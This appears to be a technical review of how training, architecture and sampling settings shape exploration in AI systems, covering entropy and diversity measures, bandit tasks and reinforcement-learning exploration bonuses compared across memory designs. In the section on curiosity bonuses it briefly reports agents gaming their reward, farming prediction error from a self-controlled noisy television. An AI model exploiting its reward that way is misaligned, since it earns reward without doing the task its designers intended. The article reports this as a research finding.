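# How much of an AI system's exploratory or conservative behaviour comes from training, and how much from architecture

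## What is being asked, and how the behaviour is measured

In the study of decision-making, exploration means choosing an option to learn about it, and exploitation means choosing the option that looks best now. Anything that acts repeatedly under uncertainty has to balance the two, and AI systems do so very differently. One game-playing agent explores every room of a maze, while another repeats the first route that earned it points. Similarly, one language model (a system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) gives a new metaphor for each request, while another keeps reusing the same one.

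The systems are neural networks, each with a fixed design, or architecture, and a very large set of numbers, the weights, that training adjusts. An exploratory or conservative habit might come from the architecture, from what training did to the weights, or from both together. The answer matters to anyone who wants a more adventurous or more careful system, because it determines whether they should redesign the network, gather different data, alter a late stage of training or just change a setting. It is hard to find because "training" covers several different processes, "exploratory" covers several different behaviours, and different ways of measuring those behaviours often give conflicting results.

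### The possible causes

Architecture is the design of a network's layers, memory and connections, as distinct from the values its weights take in training. Most current language models are transformers, which can use earlier text directly when processing each new piece. A recurrent network instead passes a memory of limited size from one step to the next. This difference could affect exploration, since a system with no record of which options it has tried cannot deliberately try the others.

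The prediction objective is what the network learns to predict. Most language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), though some learn to predict several tokens at once. The objective is part of training, and the same main body of layers can be trained on either objective. People often classify it as architecture, partly because a new objective tends to come with extra output layers.

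Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The result, before any further tuning, is called a base model. The documents themselves may make the model more exploratory or conservative. If they contain ten thousand solutions by one method and three by another, the base model will probably use the first method more often.

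Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually comes in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, developers train it towards answers that people or other models preferred to the alternatives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem several times, a checker marks each final answer, and an update makes successful attempts more likely. In this last stage, developers often penalise the model for drifting from the reference model, the one from which reinforcement learning started. They sometimes also add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching new states or giving new answers. Agents that learn to play games often have no pretraining and are trained only by reinforcement learning.

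Finally, settings chosen at the time of use can affect behaviour without changing the model's weights. Temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before it draws a token, so a low temperature alone can make a model look conservative. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of p. These settings also include the wording of the prompt and, on some models, the option to produce written reasoning before the answer.

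### Four behaviours

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Seeking information means choosing an action for what its result will reveal. Taking risks means accepting a wider range of outcomes, including bad ones, for the chance of a better one. Departing from an established procedure means dropping a method that has worked so far, or that the system's instructions specify, and trying another. A system can show one of these behaviours without the others. A model could write fifty different poems and still choose the same lever fifty times, and an agent that inspects every option before it commits may be exploring in order to avoid risk.

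A single action can also be ambiguous. A player who leaves a familiar slot machine for an unfamiliar one might be acting from curiosity, a taste for gambling or a slip of the finger. Psychologists use a test called the Horizon Task to help tell these apart. Luo, Xiong and colleagues analysed data from 1,392 people on this task in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026). Players choose between two machines with unknown average payoffs. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, so a player may have seen one machine three times and the other only once. The player then has either one free choice or six. What the player learns from a free choice is useful only if more choices follow. When players have six choices left instead of one, any increase in how often they choose the lesser-known machine is directed exploration, a deliberate preference for the informative option, and any increase in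 the noise in their choices is random exploration. A taste for gambling should show up about equally in both conditions, so comparing them largely removes its effect.

Luo and colleagues found that both kinds of exploration increased with the longer horizon. Random exploration is hard to measure, however, because it is whatever the fitted choice model leaves unexplained, and a more flexible model might explain more. They therefore trained neural networks of several designs to predict the first free choice. The networks were right about 81% of the time when one choice remained and 73% when six did, a gap similar to that of a simple statistical model. A good part of the extra variability at the longer horizon is therefore probably random, at least in people.

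In people, these tests mostly do not measure a single underlying disposition. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people eleven measures of exploration, seven from behavioural tasks and four from questionnaires. The behavioural measures barely correlated with one another, and the statistical model that fitted best treated each as specific to its task. Erratic behaviour does not explain this, because people who repeated the study a month later tended to approach each task as they had before. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports somewhat stronger agreement. Across three slot-machine tasks, the rate at which people switched options correlated at 0.36 to 0.49. Correlations for estimates of directed exploration were generally weaker, at 0.39 for one pair of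 tasks and 0.12 and 0.17 for the others. These results do not prove that the behaviours are also separate in AI systems, but they are a good reason not to treat one task as a test of a general tendency.

### Policy entropy

The standard gauge of exploration during reinforcement learning is policy entropy. A policy is the rule, held in the network's weights, that gives each possible action or token its probability, and its entropy is a number for how widely it spreads that probability:

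$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a policy gives three options the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which add up to 1.03 nats. Raising $e$ to that power gives the effective number of options, about 2.8, which means the policy's choice is as uncertain as an even choice among 2.8 options. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.11 nats, or about 1.1 effective options. A policy with zero entropy always does the same thing, and researchers call a fall to near zero during reinforcement learning entropy collapse.

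Temperature directly changes this number. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they sum to one. At a temperature of 2, the lopsided policy above goes from 1.1 effective options to 1.8 with no change in its weights. At 0.5, the more even policy drops from 2.8 to 2.3. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would leave the lopsided policy with a single option and an entropy of zero. Anyone comparing the entropy of two models therefore has to use the same temperature and top-p settings for both.

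A language model faces such a choice at every token, so researchers need a way to sum up thousands of them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compute the entropy $H_t$ at each token, average it over the length $|y|$ of a response $y$, and then average over responses and over the prompts $x$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

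$$H(\pi, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

Average entropy doesn't show where in an answer the model had a real choice. If a 100-token answer has ten tokens with an entropy of 1.03 nats each and ninety with zero entropy, the average is 0.10 nats, about the same as if the model were very slightly unsure at every token. Entropy also doesn't measure differences in meaning. A model split between "begin" and "start" gets the same score as one split between two different proofs.

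### Measures of finished answers

To better capture differences in meaning, researchers compare whole answers, usually with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a text so that texts with related content get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the answers are unrelated. One minus the similarity is the distance, and the average distance over all pairs of answers to a prompt is a common measure of output diversity.

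An average distance of 0.3 is hard to picture, however. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, convert the similarities into an effective number, much as ecologists count effective species. For $n$ answers, one puts all the pairwise similarities into an $n \times n$ table, divides it by $n$ and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which describe how the similarity is concentrated. They are never negative and they sum to one, so the entropy formula applies to them as it does to probabilities:

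$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. In between, it depends on what the embedding treats as similar. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, and a Vendi score of 1.5. Sixteen answers, each at 0.7 from all the others, score only 3.9. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. With that embedding model, sixteen different ideas could easily score about 4.

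Counting distinct phrases requires no embedding. The score is the number of different runs of $n$ words (n-grams) in a set of answers, divided by the total number of runs. "Time is a river, time is a thief" has seven two-word runs, of which five are different, so it scores 0.71. Longer texts score lower simply because they repeat common phrases, so some versions correct for length.

Where a checker can mark answers right or wrong, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice nobody knows $p$, so one samples $n$ attempts, counts the $c$ correct ones, and works out how often a random set of $k$ of them would include a success:

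$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Model rankings can reverse as $k$ grows. Suppose one model solves half of all problems 90% of the time and the other half never, while a second solves every problem 30% of the time. On a single attempt, the first model scores 45% and the second 30%. With sixteen attempts, the first reaches its ceiling of 50%, while the second exceeds 99%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore reports the whole curve from one attempt to 256. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that at large $k$, the measure mostly records whether a model has any chance of solving a problem, however small. A model that applies one method to every problem and makes an arithmetic error 70% of the time would produce the same curve as the second model, so high pass@k is not always a sign of varied reasoning, though people often read it that way.

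### Measures of choices

For actions taken to gain information, the usual test is a bandit task: a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.) The usual score is regret, the average payoff that an agent gives up by not choosing the best option every time. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

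where $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$. If the better of two options pays 10 on average and the worse one 6, three plays of the worse one cost 12.

Low regret is no proof of good exploration. An agent that happens on the best option at the first play and never looks elsewhere has a regret of zero and has explored nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, therefore also fitted choice models that estimate random and directed exploration separately, and compared people with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In a simple task with two options and ten rounds, the language models explored at roughly human levels once they could reason in writing first. In a harder task, where the payoffs of four options drifted over 300 rounds, they fell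 short of people in directed exploration. In certain conditions their regret was similar to the human figure all the same, so regret alone would have missed the difference. (The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better.)

The simplest measure of risk-taking is the amount staked in a gamble. Suppose a model has 100 points and is offered a single bet that returns two and a half times the stake half of the time and nothing otherwise. Each point staked returns 1.25 on average, so an agent that cared only about the average would stake everything. The less a model stakes, the more average return it gives up to avoid a loss. Because the bet is offered only once, the model has nothing to learn from it, so information-seeking doesn't affect the measurement. The odds still affect how the stake should be interpreted, because a large stake on a bet that loses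 points on average may reflect bad arithmetic as much as boldness.

There is no standard measure of how readily a model departs from an established procedure. One way to measure it is to build a task in which the familiar or prescribed method works but another works better, and count how often the model switches. A second task, in which the familiar method is still best, is needed for comparison, because a model that abandons its method in both tasks is merely unreliable.

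### Where the measures disagree

Different measures of output diversity can give opposite results, and this was central to a dispute over language models in 2025 and 2026. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argued that models both repeat themselves and resemble one another, relying heavily on embedding similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) then measured the same kind of open-ended answers in 25 ways, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

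Eight annotators first rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, then rated content and form separately. The similarity of whole-answer embeddings correlated with the content ratings at 0.417, while a measure that matched the answers sentence by sentence, using the same embedding model, reached 0.606. Whole-answer embeddings had no significant correlation with the form ratings (0.140). One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5. With 90 pairs, the gap between 0.417 and 0.606 is only suggestive. The researchers had also edited some pairs to vary their form while keeping their content, which would tend to weaken any link between embeddings and form. Still, it seems safe to say that an embedding of a whole answer mostly captures its topic and broad content, which answers to the same prompt share anyway.

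Qiu and colleagues next compared answers from 18 models. On their scale, 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as random answers to random prompts. The models scored 0.905 when compared using embeddings, which makes them nearly indistinguishable by that measure. They scored 0.341 on BLEU, which measures shared wording, and 0.115 on a comparison of opening phrases. To measure change over time, the researchers compared one release per year from each of five model families. The differences between families changed as follows between 2024 and 2026.

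| Difference between models | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distance between whole-answer embeddings | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence difference in content | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length of answers | +31.5% |
| Richness of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

Models appear to be converging if you look only at the top row, and diverging if you look only at the second. Variety within a single model is a separate question. It changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of them each model's answers became more alike.

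Even an agreed measure needs a baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score around 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that any coherent writer who keeps to the subject would produce answers that score higher than 0.11. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 even when the answers contained different ideas, with the figure depending on how they identified the ideas. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' 2025 paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the original effect remains. Nobody has collected a matched set of human answers, so it is unknown how much of the effect is specific to models.

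Wording can also vary while meaning does not. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured both in stories written by one family of models. Over post-training, a length-corrected count of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, indicating much more varied wording, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, indicating much less varied meaning.

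Errors also complicate the measurement. Suppose one model gives a single correct solution to a mathematics problem half of the time and spreads the other half evenly over ten different mistakes, while a second model divides its attempts evenly among four correct solutions. The first model is more exploratory by entropy, with 6.3 effective answers against 4, but all of its extra variety comes from mistakes. Training that improves accuracy will remove this variety, and it would be odd to call that a loss.

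Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose an "effective entropy" that adds up the entropy terms of correct answers only. In the example, it is 0.35 nats for the first model and 1.39 for the second. But it also depends on the total probability of the correct answers, so it still mixes accuracy with variety. To compare two training methods more cleanly, the team took the 441 problems on which both resulting models had at least eight correct attempts out of 32. For each problem, they drew exactly eight correct attempts from each model and grouped them by mathematical strategy, using a rule they had checked against human judgements. One method yielded 2.31 strategies per problem and the other 2.68. Because the number of correct attempts was the same, higher accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. However, the comparison covers only problems that both models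 solve fairly often, so it leaves out hard problems, where variety might matter most.

### How to attribute a behaviour to a cause

Researchers can test whether a factor affects behaviour by changing only that factor. For architecture, they can train two designs on the same data, with the same objective and rewards, and run them at the same settings. For a stage of post-training, they can compare the model just before and just after that stage. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for a setting at the time of use, by keeping the prompt fixed and switching a model's built-in reasoning on or off.

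Comparisons between released products rarely meet this standard, because two models from different companies differ in design, data, objective and every stage of tuning. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that size and architecture changed between releases along with everything else, so their figures don't establish what caused the trend they report. Controlled experiments are also difficult, because a new design may learn faster than the old one. The investigator then has to equalise the amount of data, the amount of computation or the level of skill reached, and the result can depend on which they choose. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also produce models that behave differently, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

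A method that increases diversity does not show what reduced it in the first place. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase diversity, found that it barely helped, and concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampler's failure is not evidence about other settings, and showed that rewording the prompt raised diversity as measured by embeddings. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so even this conclusion depends on the measure. And if a better prompt restores some variety, training may still have removed it.

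The shares due to architecture and training are hardest to define when the two interact. Let $Y(a,t)$ be the amount of exploration, on some agreed measure, with architecture $a$ and training $t$, where 0 is the old version of each and 1 is the new. The total change is $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$. An investigator who swaps the architecture first credits it with $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$, its effect under the old training. One who swaps the training first credits the architecture with $Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$, its effect under the new training. If the two effects add, these figures are equal and each cause has a definite share of the change. If they interact, the figures differ, both are correct, and neither cause has a single percentage. For example, a memory and training that rewards using it each do little without the other. When both are necessary, no particular fraction of the result is due to the memory. Averaging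 over the two orders does give a single figure, but only by an accounting convention.

Percentages also depend on what the investigator varied. If a hundred models had the same architecture, architecture would account for none of the differences between them, however much it contributed to the behaviour they share. The claims that hold up are narrower, such as how much a particular measure changed when one architecture replaced another under a specific training setup.

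## Comparing network designs under the same training: reinforcement learning agents

Game-playing and robot-control agents are the easiest AI systems in which to change the architecture alone. They are small and learn in simulators, and a researcher can replace the network while keeping the task, the reward and the learning algorithm the same. However, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, unlike a language model in pretraining, which learns from documents that other people collected. Two designs trained under identical rules therefore soon learn from different experiences, and an agent with a slight early advantage may reach parts of the task that the other never reaches.

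In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) combined six network designs with two exploration bonuses and several reward schemes. They found that the effect of the design depended heavily on the rest of the training. Much of this is due to how the bonuses work.

### How an exploration bonus works

Many tasks pay a reward only after a long run of correct actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a maze of rooms, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent that starts out acting at random rarely reaches one, and until it does, the learning algorithm has no success to build on. An exploration bonus gives the algorithm something to work with in the meantime. At each step $t$, the agent trains on

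$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the task's own reward and $i_t$ is the bonus, which is larger when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, or state. The bonus exists only during training, so any exploratory habit that outlasts it must be in the weights.

The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a state. If the agent has visited state $s$ $n(s)$ times, the bonus might be $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, which is 0.5 on the fourth visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works on a small grid, but in a video game almost every screen differs from the others by at least a few pixels, so nearly every count would be one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates how probable each screen is, and the pseudo-count is calculated from how much that estimate changes after the agent sees the screen. A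 new screen that resembles familiar ones is then treated as partly familiar. An agent with this bonus explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

Another approach treats surprise as a sign of novelty. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained a network to predict the result of each action and made the bonus proportional to its squared error:

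$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a list of numbers that describes the next state, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction of that list, and $\eta$ sets the scale of the bonus. Predictions improve wherever the agent spends time, so the bonus fades there and the agent gets a larger bonus by going somewhere else. An agent trained this way, with no reward from the game, got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

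Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, made the prediction task arbitrary. A target network with random weights, which never change, turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network trains to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus:

$$i = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2$$

The second network learns to copy the meaningless numbers that the first network produces. It copies them well only for observations similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that the agent is somewhere new. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received this error as a bonus, a method known as RND, averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human player scores 4,753.

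### The attraction to noise

A bonus for prediction error can keep an agent from exploring, because some things stay unpredictable however long it watches them. If the agent can see a television showing static, its predictions of the next image will always be wrong, and it will earn more reward by watching the screen than by exploring. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Pathak and colleagues chose their features to leave out irrelevant movement, such as leaves in a breeze. They trained the feature network to work out, from two consecutive observations, which action the agent had taken between them. The movement of leaves doesn't help with that task, so training doesn't push the features to represent it.

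This defence is weaker when the agent itself sets off the noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze with a television that the agent controlled, which let it reward itself without making any progress. The problem also arose unplanned in Burda and colleagues' work on RND. When they replaced the RND bonus with one for errors in predicting the next observation, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge fell to 400, far below the score with no bonus. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent on the boundary could not predict which room it would be in next. RND does not have this weakness, because its target is a fixed function of what the agent currently sees, with no randomness.

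*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a test on a 30-by-30 grid where half of the cells show a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels on every visit, and the other half show patterns that an agent can learn. With one curiosity reward from 1991, the agent's prediction network had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells after 35,000 steps. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the network had learned essentially nothing there. Another curiosity reward from the same year reduced the error to 2.94.

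*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes a different fix, which rewards the agent when its prediction error rises and penalises it when the error falls. The penalty for turning away from the television cancels the reward for turning towards it, so the agent no longer gains overall by watching.

Novelty bonuses can also change how an agent deals with danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often began interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggested that the bonus for dangerous situations stays high because these situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. Someone who saw only the finished agent might conclude that it preferred risk, when its training had rewarded novelty.

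### Bonuses that restart with each episode

The bonuses described so far accumulate over all of training. This suits a game with a fixed map, but in many tasks the map changes with every episode (one attempt from start to finish). In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined three bonuses designed for such tasks. All three included a count of visits within the current episode, which their inventors had treated as minor. When Henaff and colleagues removed this count, all three methods failed to learn.

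Counting observations within an episode doesn't help an agent distinguish new places from old ones if the observations never repeat. This happens in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, because each observation includes a clock. Counting positions instead let the agent solve only one of two test tasks, and counting on-screen messages let it solve only the other.

The bonus that Henaff and colleagues proposed, called E3B, replaces counts with a measure that works for any list of features:

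$$b_t = x_t^\top C^{-1} x_t, \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $x_t$ lists the features of the state at step $t$, and the matrix $C$ records the features seen earlier in the episode. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the calculation possible before any features have been seen. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ is 1, and the agent has seen the features (1, 0) four times. Then $C$ has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Seeing (1, 0) again gives a bonus of 1/5, or 0.2. Seeing (0, 1), which is new, gives 1. The partly familiar (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.36/5 + 0.64, or about 0.71. Feature lists that give the same bonus lie on an ellipse, hence the name "elliptical". If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be roughly one divided by the number of visits in the episode. E3B learns its features by the method of Pathak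 and colleagues, so it mostly ignores things like clocks.

NovelD, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, is one of the three bonuses that Henaff and colleagues examined. It rewards the agent for crossing from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory:

$$b_t = \max\big(w(s_{t+1}) - \alpha\, w(s_t),\, 0\big) \quad \text{if this is the first visit to } s_{t+1} \text{ in the episode, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

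The novelty $w$ of a state is its RND error, which carries over from one episode to the next. In the inventors' tests, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best. With that setting, an agent that steps from a familiar tile with a novelty of 0.2 to a new one with a novelty of 1 earns 0.9. A step between two familiar tiles earns at most 0.1, and a return to a tile already visited that episode earns nothing. In a test with two long corridors and two short ones, an agent with RND alone made nearly all its visits to the short ones, while an agent with NovelD visited all four about equally.

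### Six designs under the same bonuses

Burda and colleagues had already tried RND with two designs, a recurrent network and a convolutional one that carried no memory from step to step. The ranking depended on the discount factor, a training setting that determines how much later rewards count. The recurrent network did worse with a factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to 37% of its full value, but better with 0.999, which reduces it to only 90%.

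These results also varied a lot from run to run. When the researchers repeated the best convolutional setting with ten random seeds instead of five, the average changed greatly. They suspected that a few early choices, such as going left or right out of the first room, determined how a whole run turned out.

Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with six network designs. Five of them compress the past into a memory of fixed size. The GRU and LSTM are standard recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep, RetNet lets older information decay, GatedDeltaNet uses a gated form of linear attention, and Mamba-2 is a state-space model. The sixth design, a control, has no memory. The researchers left out transformers, whose record of the past grows with each step, because transformers would have required a different training setup.

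Every design was trained separately with no bonus, with E3B and with NovelD. Within each task, all the designs used the same learning algorithm and settings. The bonus formulas used only the current observation, not the network's memory, so the design could not affect how a given observation was scored. Each combination was run with ten seeds, for a total of 1,800 training runs.

The researchers used three tasks. In MysteryPath, an invisible path crosses a grid from a start to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can find the way by trial and error. In MemoryS13, the agent must find an object near the start, walk down a corridor to a fork, and turn towards the matching object. It can see only a 3-by-3 area, so it has to go and look at the first object. An agent that guesses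 at the fork succeeds half of the time. In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols one at a time and must repeat them in reverse order.

These are the average success rates without a bonus and with E3B, when the only reward came at the end of an episode:

| Design | MysteryPath, no bonus | MysteryPath, E3B | MemoryS13, no bonus | MemoryS13, E3B | TinyReproduce, no bonus | TinyReproduce, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
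| GRU | .14 | .18 | .50 | .92 | .90 | .90 |
| LSTM | .14 | .17 | .50 | .98 | .91 | .93 |
| RetNet | .16 | .56 | .49 | .91 | .00 | .00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | .17 | .63 | .76 | .97 | .33 | .31 |
| Mamba-2 | .20 | .34 | .86 | .76 | .01 | .01 |
| No memory | .06 | .00 | .35 | .50 | .00 | .00 |

### An interaction in numbers

On MysteryPath, neither a better memory nor a bonus achieves much alone. Let $Y(a,t)$ again be the result with architecture $a$ and training $t$, where architecture 0 is the GRU and 1 is RetNet, and training 0 has no bonus and 1 has E3B. The four results are

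$$Y(0,0) = .14, \quad Y(1,0) = .16, \quad Y(0,1) = .18, \quad Y(1,1) = .56$$

Replacing the GRU with RetNet raises success by .02 without the E3B bonus and by .38 with it. Adding the bonus raises success by .04 for the GRU and by .40 for RetNet. If the two effects simply added up, RetNet with E3B would score .20. It scores .56, and the extra .36 comes from combining the two changes. The architecture's share of the total improvement is therefore 5% if it is changed first and 90% if the bonus is added first.

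Chance differences between runs can't explain this, since RetNet's worst seed with E3B scored .48 and its best seed without a bonus scored .23. It also doesn't seem that the GRU simply needed a larger bonus. In preliminary tests, increasing the bonus's weight tenfold raised RetNet's score from .30 to .475 but lowered the GRU's from .175 to .133. Some other setting might still have suited the GRU better, because the same settings aren't necessarily equally good for every design.

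The agent without memory did worse with E3B, falling from .06 to almost zero. With the bonus, it headed for new tiles but could not remember which ones were safe, and it lost the occasional success it had achieved by wandering. The drop does not show that the agent explored less.

### Tasks where the pattern changes

On MemoryS13, the E3B exploration bonus made the designs perform more alike. Without it, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet did no better than guessing on any seed, while GatedDeltaNet learned the task on eight of ten seeds and Mamba-2 on nine. With it, those first three designs learned the task on all ten seeds, and the gap between the GRU and GatedDeltaNet shrank from 0.26 to 0.05.

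Some of this narrowing occurs because success rates can't exceed 1. On a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near the limits, the spread among the designs is about the same with E3B as without it. Counting the seeds that learned the task avoids this problem, and by that measure E3B still gets the three failing designs to learn the task.

Final success rates also don't show how quickly an agent learns. E3B did not raise Mamba-2's final success rate, but Mamba-2 typically reached a sustained success rate of 75% after 1.3 million steps with E3B, compared with 5.3 million without it.

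The designs that failed without a bonus still had the necessary memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the first object from the contents of each network's memory. It scored .93 (.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for the GRU trained without a bonus, which failed the task on every seed. It scored at least .94 even for untrained networks. The object's identity seems to enter the memory almost automatically, and training without a bonus gave the GRU too little incentive to use it. This test covered only two seeds per combination, so the figures are rough.

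On TinyReproduce, neither bonus changed any design's success rate by more than .08. The agent has no control over which symbols it sees, so there is nothing to explore. NovelD could not have made a difference, because its bonus was zero on this task. The GRU and LSTM reproduced about 90% of the sequences, while RetNet reproduced none. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking on MysteryPath with a bonus, so the designs evidently can't be put in a single order from worst memory to best.

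Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the three patterns to what the reward trains the network to do. On MysteryPath, the reward depends only on reaching the goal, so nothing directly trains the network to remember the path, and a bonus helps only designs that can retain it anyway. On MemoryS13, the agent has to remember only a single fact, which every design with memory can do once the agent goes to look for it. The researchers proved a theorem that accounts for the null result on TinyReproduce, but their explanation of the other two patterns is an interpretation. The three tasks also differ in many ways besides what their rewards train.

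### Changing the reward on one task

A stronger test keeps the task and changes only the reward. In one version of MysteryPath, the agent received 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The designs then scored differently even without a bonus: RetNet reached .75, GatedDeltaNet .67, Mamba-2 .44, the GRU .31 and the LSTM .26. Architecture can therefore matter on this task without a bonus. Adding E3B reduced the average of the five from .49 to .39, probably because seeking new tiles interfered with a reward that already guided the agent well. NovelD, which gives its bonus less and less often, raised the average slightly, to .51.

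Another version rewarded the agent with less than a thousandth of a point for returning to tiles it had already visited. The agent again received frequent rewards, but it learned nothing useful from them. Without a bonus, all five designs with memory fell to between .02 and .07. With the E3B bonus, RetNet recovered to .55 and GatedDeltaNet to .62. Whether frequent rewards make a bonus unnecessary therefore depends on whether they reward the behaviour the task requires.

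### A small penalty that stopped exploration

The most striking result came from a version that deducted 1/128 of a point, or about 0.008, for each step off the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the best possible policy as unchanged, because a perfect run has no falls. An agent that doesn't know the path will usually have to fall a few times to find it, but seven falls lose it only about 0.05 points, while success earns a full point, so trying is still well worthwhile.

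Without a bonus, all six designs still had a success rate of .00, and none of their agents reached the goal in any evaluation over 20 million steps. Early in training, falls are frequent and success is extremely rare, so the agent experiences almost nothing but penalties. It learns to avoid them by staying on tiles it knows are safe, so it cannot discover that the goal is worth reaching. By the end, the typical agent never fell, and every episode ran to its limit of 128 steps.

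This did not show up in policy entropy, which stayed high throughout because the agents moved randomly among the safe tiles. Their behaviour was both very unpredictable and very conservative, so anyone using entropy to measure exploration would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Either bonus restored success in the five designs with memory. With E3B, their success rates were almost the same as without the penalty: .17 for the GRU and LSTM, .31 for Mamba-2, .55 for RetNet and .58 for GatedDeltaNet. The agent without memory stayed at or near zero. In the runs with reported timing, the first success came within 10,000 steps.

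The bonuses may not have worked by outweighing the penalty. E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step, but NovelD's averaged only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues take this as proof that the relative sizes of bonus and penalty don't fully explain the effect. The averages don't quite prove this, because NovelD gives a bonus only for first visits. If it gave one on fewer than about three steps in ten, a typical bonus would have been larger than the penalty.

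A similar penalty for movement on MemoryS13 did not have this effect. The researchers say that MemoryS13 offers no comparable safe place, but their appendix describes an action that lets the agent avoid the penalty indefinitely. A more likely reason may be that guessing at the fork earns the reward half the time, so the agent learns early that moving can earn a reward.

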